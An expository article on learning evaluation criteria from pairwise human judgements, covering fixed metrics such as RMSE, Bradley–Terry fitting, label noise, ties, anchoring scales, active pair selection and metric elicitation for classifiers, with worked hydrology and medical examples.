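# Learning evaluation criteria from pairwise human judgements

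## Fixed metrics and pairwise human judgements

Learning evaluation criteria from pairwise human judgements is a way to find out how people tell better results from worse ones. Annotators, often experts in the field, compare two results at a time and record which they prefer. Researchers then fit a statistical model to these choices, looking for a rule that explains them and can be applied to results nobody has compared. The judgements have come from hydrologists, chemists and materials scientists, and from people reading research proposals or the answers of language models.

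Evaluators more commonly score results with a fixed metric, a formula they choose before seeing any results. Fixed metrics take little effort to apply, and two people who apply the same one to the same data get the same number. A criterion is the looser rule by which a person judges one result better than another, whether or not that person could write it down. The case for learning criteria from people is that a fixed metric and a person's criterion can rank results differently, which even a very small example can show.

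### RMSE, R-squared and a flood that arrives late

Root mean square error, or RMSE, measures how far a simulation lies from the observations. With simulated values $S_i$ and observed values $O_i$ at $n$ points in time,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(S_i - O_i)^2}$$

A lower RMSE is better, and zero is a perfect match. Squaring the errors gives large ones much more weight than small ones, so one error of 8 adds as much to the sum as 64 errors of 1. RMSE has the same units as the data, so a value of 3 may be excellent for a large river and very poor for a stream.

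R-squared removes the units by dividing the squared error by the spread of the observations around their mean $\bar{O}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (S_i - O_i)^2}{\sum_i (O_i - \bar{O})^2}$$

A perfect simulation has an R-squared of 1. A simulation no better than repeating the observed average scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero. R-squared always stays between 0 and 1 for a linear regression with an intercept, scored on the data used to fit it, but not for an arbitrary simulation. Hydrologists apply the same expression to simulated river flow and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, after the two researchers who introduced it in 1970. *Introducing the Model Fidelity Metric* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes it as one minus the ratio of the squared RMSE to the variance of the observations, so for any one set of observations, RMSE and Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency always rank competing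 simulations in the same order.

Suppose a river gauge records flows of 1, 1, 9, 1, 1 over five time steps, a quiet river with one flood. The average is 2.6. Three forecasts compete:

| Forecast | Flow at each step | Sum of squared errors | RMSE | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line at the average | 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6, 2.6 | 51.2 | 3.20 | 0 |
| No flood at all | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 64 | 3.58 | −0.25 |
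| Right flood, one step late | 1, 1, 1, 9, 1 | 128 | 5.06 | −1.5 |

The flat line is off by 1.6 at each of the four quiet steps and by 6.4 at the flood, so its total squared error is 4 × 2.56 + 40.96 = 51.2. The late forecast is exact at three steps and off by 8 at the other two, so its total is 128. The flat line therefore ranks first. The late forecast ranks last, behind a forecast that nothing will happen, even though it is the only one that includes a flood. Someone deciding whether to move people off a flood plain may well want the late forecast.

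Meteorologists and hydrologists call this mechanism a double penalty. The late forecast is penalised once for missing the flood at step three and again for showing it at step four. Magyar and Sambridge (2023), in *Hydrological objective functions and ensemble averaging with the Wasserstein distance*, attribute the problem to the way RMSE and similar metrics compare each moment only with the same moment in the other series. Any shift in time is then counted as an error in height. Where a river rises steeply, even a small shift produces a large error, although the two curves may look nearly identical to a person. Seibert, Ehret and Zehe (2016) observed that hydrologists routinely assess magnitude errors in streamflow simulations but rarely consider timing errors.

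A different fixed metric reverses the ranking. The Wasserstein distance, which Magyar and Sambridge adapt to river flow, is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution of water into the other. In the squared form they favour, the work for each unit of water is the square of the distance it moves. Turning the observed flow into the late forecast means moving 8 of the 13 units by one step, which takes 8 units of work. Turning it into the flat line takes 12, so the late forecast now ranks above the flat line. But the method first scales both series to the same total, so it gives the flat line at 2.6 and the forecast of no flood at 1 the same score, although the second predicts less than half as much water.

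Choosing a formula therefore means deciding which errors matter, and that decision affects real models as well as the five-step toy. In *Metrics that matter*, Wagener, Knoben and colleagues (2026) tuned 47 hydrological models to ten very different river catchments, using eight metrics in turn as the target, and checked how well the tuned models reproduced 15 features of the flow. No metric was best for all 15. The choice of metric made a significant difference to eight of them, including total runoff, high flows and low flows, and it often mattered more than the choice of model. Few modellers seem to treat the choice of metric as a decision. In an informal review of 60 modelling studies, Wagener and colleagues found that most gave little or no reason for their metric. When studies did give a reason, it was often that the metric is widely used or that earlier studies had used it.

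The late flood is not always the better forecast. It is nearly perfect if a time step is an hour, but if a time step is a month, people relying on it may put out sandbags long after the water has gone. A reservoir manager who cares only about total volume has no reason to prefer either the late flood or the flat line, since both add up to 13. People can also be misled by a curve because it looks like a flood. The example shows only that a person's criterion and a fixed metric can disagree for a reason the person could defend. Whether experts' choices contain anything that a better choice of existing metric would not also capture is a harder, empirical question.

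### Why people compare and do not rate

A pairwise comparison records only which of two items an annotator prefers, sometimes with a tie allowed, so it needs no rating scale. Marks out of five are the more obvious way to learn a person's criterion, but each mark depends on the annotator's private scale as well as on the item. Two annotators who think equally well of an item may give it a 3 and a 4, and the same annotator's standard for a 3 may drift over an afternoon.

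Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, ran a small test of the supposed advantages of pairwise judgements. Eight people answered ten questions in each of three tasks: rating from 1 to 5 how well a caption fitted its image, choosing which of two images had the better-fitting caption, and choosing the better of two captions for one image. The ratings show the problem with scales, since six people gave one caption a 1 or 2 and the other two gave it a 5.

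Comparing was only slightly faster than rating, averaging 9.5 seconds per question in both versions against 10.2 for rating. Three of the eight participants were slower when comparing across images than when rating, and four were slower when comparing captions for the same image. Minni and colleagues acknowledge that this is no significant advantage, and point out that a comparison involves about twice as much reading. They still count their hypothesis of faster comparison as supported, relying on an earlier study by Bethi and colleagues in which rating paintings took 27 seconds and comparing them took 10. Comparing may save time mainly when items are quick to look at but slow to judge, though the caption data alone do not establish this.

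Agreement between annotators is the better argument for comparisons. To make the tasks comparable, Minni and colleagues converted each person's ratings into implied comparisons, leaving out pairs that the person had rated equal. Two annotators then agreed on 85% of pairs on average when they had rated, 95% when they had compared across images and 90% when they had compared captions for the same image. The 95% figure overstates the advantage of comparing, because the items in those pairs were on average 2.6 points apart on the five-point scale, far enough for the answer to be obvious. The same-image pairs were only 1.2 points apart, closer to the average difference of about 1.4 points between the ten captions in the rating task, so 90% against 85% is the fairer contrast, and it still favours comparing. With eight people and ten questions, this is weak evidence, and hydrologists judging plots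 of river flow have agreed more closely on ratings than on comparisons.

A rating can take many values, whereas a comparison carries at most one bit of information, and a set of ratings can be converted into comparisons afterwards. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) cites the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that this conversion cannot improve an estimate. Collecting comparisons directly is therefore worthwhile only if people compare more reliably than they rate. In the paper's experiments across a variety of tasks, individual scores were often significantly noisier than individual comparisons, and comparisons gave more accurate estimates when their own noise was low enough.

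Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, as judgements accumulate, the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate for comparisons as for scores, apart from constant factors. So any disadvantage from getting only one bit per comparison does not grow with more items or more data. A researcher choosing between the two formats can therefore run a pilot, measure how noisy each is for the task, and decide on that basis.

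### What a comparison leaves out

A pairwise comparison does not record how much better the preferred item is, so "slightly better" and "incomparably better" are recorded identically. Asking for repeated judgements of the same pair recovers part of this information, because people split more evenly when the items are close in quality. However, estimating the difference in quality from the split requires an assumption about how the two are related.

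Minni and colleagues' modelling experiment gives a sense of how much information is lost when comparisons replace ratings. They trained one network on 9,988 caption ratings and another of the same design on 9,988 comparisons, then checked both against average human ratings of captions held out from training. Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on order, was almost the same for both, at 0.811 for ratings and 0.800 for comparisons. The gap was wider on Pearson correlation, which also depends on the spacing between scores, at 0.908 for ratings and 0.874 for comparisons. The comparisons were derived from the averaged ratings, not made by people, so the experiment measures only the information lost and doesn't test whether people are more reliable at comparing captions than at rating them.

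The second loss is more serious in practice because comparisons cannot show whether either item is good enough, however many are collected. Shah and colleagues state mathematically that the models depend only on differences in quality, so adding the same constant to every item's score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scores by convention, for instance by requiring them to sum to zero, but that zero has no meaning outside the set of items. A Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of zero, by contrast, means that a forecast does as well as always predicting the average flow. An annotator who picks the late flood over the flat line would make the same choice even if neither forecast were good enough to base a warning on. A team that needs a pass mark has to get it another way, for example by also asking for ratings or by including an item of known acceptability in the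 comparisons.

### From Thurstone to learned evaluators

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment", which made it possible to use pairwise comparisons to place items on a scale when they couldn't be measured directly. In the simplest version, as Shah and colleagues describe it, each item has an underlying quality, and the annotator perceives the difference between two qualities with some normally distributed error, then chooses the item that seems better at that moment. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952 that uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, and it remains a standard tool. Both models have been used for chess ratings, consumer research, search results and peer grading of students' work.

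These models can score only the items that were compared. Around the turn of the century, computer scientists began learning a scoring function instead of a list of scores. Minni and colleagues mention two early landmarks. In 2003, Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier treated ranking as a series of yes-or-no classifications of pairs, and in 2005, Chris Burges and colleagues trained a neural network called RankNet on pairs. The caption model builds on this work. It computes a score for each item from features of the image and the text, and training adjusts the network until the preferred item in each pair tends to score higher. Once trained, it can score a new caption without comparing it to another. Reward models, the learned scoring functions that developers use to train language models, work in much the same way.

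### A score, a formula or a written rubric

"Learning the criterion" can mean three different things, depending on what the researcher wants to hold at the end.

The caption model produces a numerical score. In the river example, it might give the late flood 1.3 and the flat line −0.4. These scores can be used to rank thousands of new forecasts, but they don't show why one forecast ranks above another.

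A formula with weights is easier to inspect. It might deduct 5 points from a forecast for each unit of error in peak height and 2 for each step of delay, so that one unit of height error counts as much as 2.5 steps of delay. But somebody must first choose what the formula measures and what form it takes, and the form can be badly wrong. An evaluator who rejects any forecast without a flood, whatever its other merits, is not using a weighted sum. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), which works from evaluators' scores rather than comparisons, proves that for some evaluators who never mark an item down for doing better on a criterion, the best linear formula does no better than random guessing, up to a constant factor. Its method assumes only that doing better on a criterion never lowers an item's score, and it adds a penalty for departing from a linear formula, so that the learned formula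 becomes more complicated only where the data support it.

A rubric is a list of written criteria, such as whether the forecast contains a flood of about the right height and whether that flood comes within one step of the real one. Experts can read, dispute and correct a rubric. But a person or a language model still has to apply it, and two readers may disagree about what counts as "about the right height". A rubric that reads well may also fail to reproduce the judgements behind it, so it needs to be tested. *GenRubric* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, includes such a test. For each query, it scores eight responses under both the generated rubric and a rubric from experts, then checks whether the two sets of scores rank each of the 28 pairs the same way. A tie under only one of the rubrics counts as an error.

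## How a score is fitted to pairwise choices

Medicinal chemists often judge from experience which molecules deserve more work, by standards they find hard to write down. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to capture that judgement in a score. They showed 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis two molecules at a time, asked which one they preferred to take further, and trained a neural network on more than 5,000 answers. The same steps work for river forecasts or research proposals: choosing pairs, collecting choices, defining a scoring function, fitting it to the choices, and testing it on comparisons left out of the fit.

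### Choosing pairs and collecting choices

Choung and colleagues started with about 1.8 million molecules from a public database. They sorted these into 1,000 clusters of similar structure and used the clusters to make the first questions cover a wide range of molecules. Before the main study, they ran two pilot rounds of 220 questions. After the first round, chemists complained that some questions offered only bad options, because both molecules had known toxic features. The team filtered such molecules out. This made the questions more useful, but the network then learned nothing about molecules of that kind, so anyone who uses the score has to apply the same filters first.

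The pilots also tested the annotators by including 20 repeats among the 220 questions, with the order and screen position changed. The chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers was about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They showed no clear preference for the left or right side of the screen. If annotators favour the first item, the analyst can estimate that habit along with the scores. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a version of the model with one extra number that multiplies the odds of the first item, like home advantage in sport.

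In the main study, the team treated all 35 chemists as a single annotator and used the whole budget to cover more molecules. No two chemists saw the same pair, so the main data cannot directly show where one chemist would have disagreed with another.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A scoring function $r(x)$ turns an item into one number, its latent score. The Bradley–Terry model links the scores of two items to the chance that an annotator prefers the first:

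$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1.1 gives the higher-scored item a 75% chance, a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%, and each further 1.1 multiplies its odds by about three. No single score can represent the preferences of an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the model can only treat such a cycle as random variation.

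The scoring function can be a list with one number per item, a weighted sum of measured features, or a neural network. The network at Novartis takes a description of a molecule's structure and some computed properties as input.

Fitting means adjusting $r$ until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Each comparison, with winner $W$ and loser $L$, adds a logistic loss of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(W) - r(L)\big)$$

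The loss is 0.29 if the winner's score is 1.1 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.39 if the winner's score is 1.1 lower. When the score is a weighted sum of features, minimising the total loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so standard statistical software can do it.

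### A worked example with two errors

Suppose a hydrologist judges forecasts by two errors. The overall error $E$ is the RMSE, and the peak error $P$ is the gap between the highest forecast flow and the highest observed flow. The scoring function is

$$r(x) = -aE(x) - bP(x)$$

and the fit has to find the weights $a$ and $b$. The hydrologist answers seven questions of two types:

| Type of question | Choices |
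|---|---|
| One forecast has an overall error 1 unit lower, the other a peak error 1 unit lower | Lower peak error 3 times, lower overall error once |
| Equal peak errors, but one forecast has an overall error 1 unit lower | Lower overall error twice, the other forecast once |

The fit starts with both weights at 1. For the first type of question, the two forecasts have equal scores, so the model predicts an even split. Judges chose the forecast with the lower peak error three times out of four, which pushes $b$ up and $a$ down. For the second type, the model predicts that judges will choose the forecast with the lower overall error 73% of the time. They chose it 67% of the time, which pushes $a$ down a little more.

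The pushes cancel when the predicted shares equal the observed ones. This requires $b - a = \ln 3 = 1.10$ for the first type and $a = \ln 2 = 0.69$ for the second, so $b$ is 1.79. One unit of peak error then counts as much as 2.6 units of overall error. The total loss over the seven choices falls from 4.71 at the starting weights to 4.16. Assigning each option a probability of one half would give a loss of 4.85.

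These weights reverse the RMSE ranking of the forecasts for the five-step river. The late flood's RMSE is 1.86 higher than the flat line's, but its peak error is 6.4 lower, so it scores 10.2 higher. Under the model, that difference gives odds of more than 25,000 to one in its favour. Seven choices cannot justify such confidence, because the hydrologist compared forecasts one unit apart and the formula assumes the same linear relationship holds for forecasts more than six units apart.

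### Testing on comparisons left out of the fit

A flexible network can match the choices it was trained on almost perfectly, including the mistakes, so it must be tested on choices left out of the fit. After every 1,000 answers, Choung and colleagues divided the data into five parts and tested the network on each part after training it on the other four. They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that the network gives the first molecule better odds in a random pair where the chemist chose the first than in a random pair where the chemist chose the second. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUROC rose from about 0.6 with 1,000 answers to more than 0.74 with 5,000 and had not levelled off. It was about 0.75 on the pilot questions, which were never used for training.

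A held-out result should be judged alongside a measure of how consistently people answer the same questions, rather than against a perfect 1. If every pair differed by 1.1 in latent score, even someone who knew the true scores would predict only 75% of the choices correctly.

If several people judged the same pair, all their votes must go in either the training set or the test set, or the test partly measures memorization. Holding out whole items is stricter still, since a new pair may otherwise consist of two molecules that were already in the training data.

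### Mistaken labels

The Bradley–Terry model gives the lower-scored item some chance of winning, and a larger chance when the scores are close. It does not account for annotators who click the wrong button or misread a plot. These mistakes also happen on easy pairs, where they add a large logistic loss. A choice that goes against a score difference of 10 adds a loss of about 10, roughly the same as 14 choices between items with equal scores, so a few mistakes can distort the whole score.

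Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, who fitted a score to materials scientists' choices between electronic band structures, deal with slips through a flip channel. Let $p$ be the Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice, and let $\varepsilon$ be the flip rate, the share of choices that the record reverses. A recorded choice for A can come about in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the record is right, or the annotator preferred B and the record is wrong:

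$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $q$ is $0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.725$. The change is small for this pair, but $q$ cannot fall below 0.05, so with an ordinary log loss a single mistaken choice adds at most 3.0 to the total, however far apart the two scores are. Okabe and colleagues also replace the log loss with one that gives very improbable choices less weight.

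To estimate the flip rate, the analyst has to assume that it is below one half, so that most of the recorded choices are right. This assumption is needed because annotators who like accurate peaks and whose choices are reversed 5% of the time produce the same data as annotators who dislike accurate peaks and whose choices are reversed 95% of the time. At a rate of exactly one half, every $q$ is 0.5 and the choices carry no information.

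The estimate also depends on pairs with a clear winner. If the better item should win 98% of 1,000 comparisons, the weaker item wins about 20 without flips and about 68 with a 5% flip rate. If the better item should win only 55% of them, the same flip rate raises the weaker item's wins from about 450 to 455, which is too small a change to notice. When $p$ is exactly one half, flips don't change the expected number of wins for either item.

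More upsets could also mean that the true scores are closer together than the fitted ones. The easiest pairs distinguish the two explanations, because judges still make slips on them but face no genuine close calls. Okabe and colleagues estimate the spread of the scores and the flip rate together, using comparisons that were not used to fit the score. When they used the training comparisons instead, their estimate of the flip rate was too low, because the network had already fitted many of the mistakes.

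A flip rate simplifies by assuming that slips are equally likely on every pair and in both directions. A minority of annotators whose preferences consistently differ from the majority's can also raise the rate, even though they have made no mistake.

### Ties

Annotators sometimes find two items too close to choose between. Leaving these ties out of the fit discards evidence that the items are close. The simplest alternative is to count a tie as half a win for each item. Butler and Whelan consider this workable for estimating scores but not for predicting how often each outcome will occur.

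Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the tie a third outcome. With $d = r(A) - r(B)$ and a number $\nu$ for the annotators' general readiness to call a tie,

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

If $\nu$ is 1, annotators call a tie in 33% of comparisons between equal items, 23% when the scores differ by 2.2, and 8% when they differ by 5. When annotators choose one item, the odds are the same as in the original model. Another extension, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that annotators cannot tell two items apart when the difference between them is below a threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes both extensions, since ties are common when people or models compare chatbot answers.

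### Connected comparisons

Pairwise choices can put two items on the same scale only if a chain of comparisons links them. Butler and Whelan show that without such a chain, the data fit equally well with any probability from 0 to 1 that the first item would beat the second.

A chain is necessary but does not guarantee that every item has a finite best score. If the late flood has won every comparison it took part in, raising its score always improves the fit a little, so its best score is infinite. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that every item has a finite best score exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Likewise, in the worked example, $b$ would have grown without limit if the hydrologist had chosen the lower peak error all four times.

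A small penalty on large scores keeps scores finite, as does adding a small fraction of a win in each direction. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) develops a version of the second method. However, the penalty then largely determines the size of an unbeaten item's lead.

Comparing far fewer than all possible pairs can connect a set. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts compare Chinese paintings in three categories of 50. The experts judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category. If they had not compared two paintings directly, they had compared both with some third painting.

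A scoring function built on features can also link separate groups of items. If hydrologists weigh peak error the same way on two rivers, weights learned on one can be used to rank forecasts for the other, even if nobody has compared forecasts across the two. The choices provide no way to test that assumption.

### What the choices leave undetermined

The zero of the scale is arbitrary, and Choung and colleagues set it with a very small penalty that pulls all scores towards zero. The unit has a meaning because the model fixes the amount of randomness in choices, so a difference of 1.1 always means a 75% chance that the higher-scored item is chosen. Some newer models estimate the randomness separately for each item, which makes the unit arbitrary too. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this and sets both the zero and the unit by adding absolute judgements of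 single items.

Any property that both items in every pair share also cancels out. Okabe and colleagues compared only crystals with the same number of atoms, so that size couldn't act as an easy clue. As a result, the choices can't show whether the experts prefer small or large crystals. The same happens on a large scale with language models, where annotators usually compare two answers to one prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that adding any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking within the prompt unchanged. A model can therefore get every held-out pair right even if its scores can't be meaningfully compared across prompts. Training on ratings prevents such shifts, because a shifted score no longer matches its rating.

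A preference for one answer also does not show which requirements it met and which the other missed, as *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, whereas anyone who has marked both answers against each requirement can work out the preference. Choices also do not separate what people value from what they happened to look at. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats each choice as a measurement, filtered by attention, of the judgement a person would reach after taking in everything relevant. For example, a hydrologist who never looks at low flows and one who looks at them but does not care about them can make the same choices, but only the first might choose differently after being reminded to look.

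### Putting separate groups on one scale

*ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of annotators who compare poems only with poems and code only with code. Their choices provide no basis for comparing a poem with a program. Search engines face this problem with every query. A document may score highly because it is excellent or because the other documents for that query are poor.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, repair this by adding a second kind of judgement. The judges in their method are language models, and the researchers used people to check the result. First, a judge reads the candidate documents for one query in groups of ten, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns its preferences into a score $\theta$ for each document. Then the judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each document. The easiest is whether its topic is clearly related to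 the query, and the hardest is whether it treats the topic in depth. Because the questions are the same for all queries, they can tie the separate scales together:

$$P(\text{document passes question } c) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau\theta + \alpha - \beta_c)\big)$$

Here $\beta_c$ is the difficulty of the question and $\gamma_c$ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad. Both are the same for all queries. Each query has its own offset $\alpha$, which sets the zero point that pairwise choices leave undetermined, and its own scale factor $\tau$, which corrects for a judge being more decisive on some queries than on others.

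Suppose the best documents for two queries both score 1.5, and the queries both have a scale factor of 1 but have offsets of −2 and +1. On the common scale, the documents score −0.5 and 2.5. In one of the paper's fits, the question of whether a document directly answers the query has a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16, so the first document has a 20% chance of passing and the second an 89% chance. The offset shifts all of a query's documents equally, so their ranking doesn't change.

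To test the common scale, Schmidt and colleagues had 46 people grade documents without seeing the scores. The adjustment raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. Part of that rise may come from the test itself, because the researchers deliberately asked people questions similar to the five they asked the judge. Even so, the adjustment clearly added useful information that the comparisons alone did not contain.

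Zhao and colleagues found that human experts' comparisons were likewise better for ranking paintings, while their ratings helped to set a common scale. Fifteen experts, five for each category of painting, both compared the paintings and rated them from 1 to 5. Their rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. Each expert made about twelve comparisons for every rating, which would favour comparisons, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. Because the comparisons gave no common scale across categories, the team used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. With these anchors, two methods of fitting the comparisons gave final scores 0.157 apart on average on the five-point scale, against 0.282 without them. Some of that convergence occurs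 because both methods pull scores towards the same anchors.

### Agreement on order without agreement on level

A common scale still needs a pass mark, and judges who rank items the same way may set it at different scores. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran nine AI models on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific assistant. Three language models then scored all 1,602 results from 0 to 10, on a written scale that defined 8 as work a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits.

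The three judges ranked the nine systems in nearly the same order (Kendall's W = 0.955), but their average scores were 5.37, 6.24 and 6.38. No system averaged 8 or more under the strictest judge, while two did under each of the others. Whether these systems appear to do acceptable work therefore depends on the judge. No human scored any of the results, so the study cannot show which judge comes closest to a scientist's standard.

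These judges gave ratings, which revealed that they disagreed about what counts as acceptable. Brueckner and colleagues also turned the ratings into comparisons by setting each judge's ratings of two systems' results on the same task against each other, which cancels the judge's general strictness. If the judges had only made comparisons, their rankings would have looked almost unanimous, and nobody could have seen this disagreement.

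### Choosing the next pair

Expert time is expensive, so researchers often use the current fit to choose which pair to ask about next. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Uncertainty sampling picks pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to even. The other approach picks the pairs whose answers carry the most Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the weights.

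The comparison with the most uncertain outcome can be far from the most informative one. For a single weight, the information in one comparison is $d^2p(1-p)$, where $d$ is the difference between the two items on that feature and $p$ is the predicted probability that the first is chosen. Uncertainty sampling favours two almost identical forecasts because the predicted outcome is near 50%, but the answer provides almost no information because $d$ is close to zero. If the weight is 1, a pair one unit apart provides 0.20 units of information, a pair two units apart 0.42, and a pair four units apart only 0.28, because by then the outcome is almost certain. With several weights, the most informative comparisons are between items that each have a large advantage on a different feature, such as a forecast that is much better overall and one that is much better at the peak, provided neither is the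 obvious winner.

A third rule, one of the methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), picks the pair whose predicted probability has the widest confidence interval, so it avoids pairs already known to be toss-ups. Choung and colleagues at Novartis used a similar rule. After every 1,000 answers, they ran the network 100 times with random parts switched off and chose the pairs whose predicted score difference varied most between runs. To keep the questions varied, they allowed at most one comparison between any two clusters in a batch. The network improved as answers came in, but by the end it had five times as much data, so the improvement does not show how much the selection helped.

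Choosing pairs at random can be hard to improve on. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters on preferences between their own answers. With the same number of labels, judges preferred the trained model almost no more often when an active method chose the pairs than when they were chosen at random, and each cycle of the active method took about 20 times as long. The active method did protect one of the smaller models from occasional collapses in general ability. The study doesn't settle whether active selection is worthwhile with expert judges, because other models supplied all the labels, only one active method was tested, and extra computing time matters less when each judgement takes a specialist several minutes.

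Choosing pairs actively also conflicts with other uses of the same data. Estimating the flip rate requires easy pairs with a clear winner, which uncertainty sampling avoids. Held-out accuracy on deliberately difficult pairs will understate the score's accuracy on ordinary ones, so a separate, randomly drawn set is a fairer test.

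## Recovering a formula for the expert's trade-offs

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two classifiers, programs that sort patients into "cancer" and "no cancer". It tries both on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer:

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90 | 10 | 180 | 720 |
| Classifier B | 80 | 20 | 60 | 840 |

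A makes 190 errors and B makes 80, so B has the higher accuracy, a fixed metric that counts all errors equally. But A finds ten more cancers and raises 120 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra cancer found. A doctor who considers a missed cancer more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer A. The right ratio depends on the task. Koyejo points out in *Model-Based Preference Optimization* that in predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend, a false alarm can mean keeping someone locked up unjustly.

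Few people could say offhand whether their ratio is 5, 12 or 50. Metric elicitation infers it by asking them to compare selected pairs of classifiers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) set out the method in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* and proved that it needs few comparisons.

### One angle for two costs

Dividing the four counts in a row by the number of patients gives the classifier's confusion matrix. True positives (TP) are the share of patients whose cancer was found, and true negatives (TN) are the share who were healthy and cleared. The patients are the same for both classifiers, so TP determines the share of missed cancers, and TN determines the share of false alarms. We can therefore describe each classifier by the pair (TP, TN), which is (0.09, 0.72) for A and (0.08, 0.84) for B.

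A linear performance metric is a weighted sum of the two:

$$\phi = m_1\,TP + m_0\,TN$$

Doubling both weights leaves every ranking unchanged, so only their ratio matters, and a single angle can express it:

$$m_1 = \cos\theta, \qquad m_0 = \sin\theta$$

At 0° only the cancers found count, and at 90° only the healthy patients cleared count. At 45° both count equally, which gives the same ranking as accuracy. If a missed cancer is seven times as bad as a false alarm, the angle is 8.1°. Classifiers A and B tie at 4.8°, where a missed cancer is 12 times as bad, so a doctor's choice between them shows whether the doctor's angle is above or below 4.8°.

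The angle also determines the best classifier. Many classifiers estimate each patient's risk $\eta$ and raise the alarm above some threshold. An alarm earns $m_1$ if the patient has cancer, and no alarm earns $m_0$ if the patient is healthy, so the best rule is to raise the alarm when

$$\eta \ge \frac{m_0}{m_1 + m_0}$$

For the doctor with a ratio of seven, the threshold is a risk of 12.5%. Finding the doctor's weights is the same task as finding their preferred threshold.

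### Halving the range

Suppose the doctor's angle is 8.1° and the analyst doesn't know it. The analyst starts with the whole range and builds the best classifier for each of five angles: 0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5° and 90°. The doctor compares each classifier with the next, in four comparisons. They prefer the one at 22.5° to the one at 45°, so the analyst discards everything above 45°. In the next round the angles are 0°, 11.25°, 22.5°, 33.75° and 45°. The doctor prefers 11.25° to 22.5°, so the range shrinks to 0° to 22.5°.

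Discarding half the range is safe because the doctor's preference has only one peak. The achievable combinations of TP and TN form a convex region, and the best classifiers lie in order of angle along its curved upper edge. Along that edge, the doctor likes each classifier better than the last up to the angle that matches their own trade-off, and likes each one less after that.

Eight rounds, or 32 comparisons, narrow the 90-degree range to 90/2⁸ degrees, about a third of a degree. For this doctor, that puts the ratio within about 0.3 of seven. Each further halving takes four more comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

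Knowing the angle to within a third of a degree gives a much less precise estimate of the ratio when the ratio is extreme, since ratios of 200 and 2,000 both correspond to angles below 0.3°. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* reports such a ratio from a choice experiment on bowel-cancer screening, in which patients and professionals on average accepted 2,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer found. That corresponds to an angle of about 0.025°, and the search would need around 15 halvings to estimate the ratio to within 10%.

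### Assumptions and wrong answers

The guarantee assumes that the doctor judges classifiers only by a weighted sum of the entries in their confusion matrices. It also requires accurate risk estimates, spread smoothly enough that a small change in the threshold changes the classifier only slightly. With a limited number of patients, the curved edge becomes a series of steps, and the search can get stuck on one of them.

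Hiranandani and colleagues tested this with simulated judges, using 28 randomly chosen sets of weights. On a real dataset of 19,020 cases, the search recovered all 28 to within 0.11 radians (6.3°). At a tolerance of 0.02 radians (1.1°), it often failed. More questions would not have helped, because the data did not contain classifiers close enough to the ideal ones.

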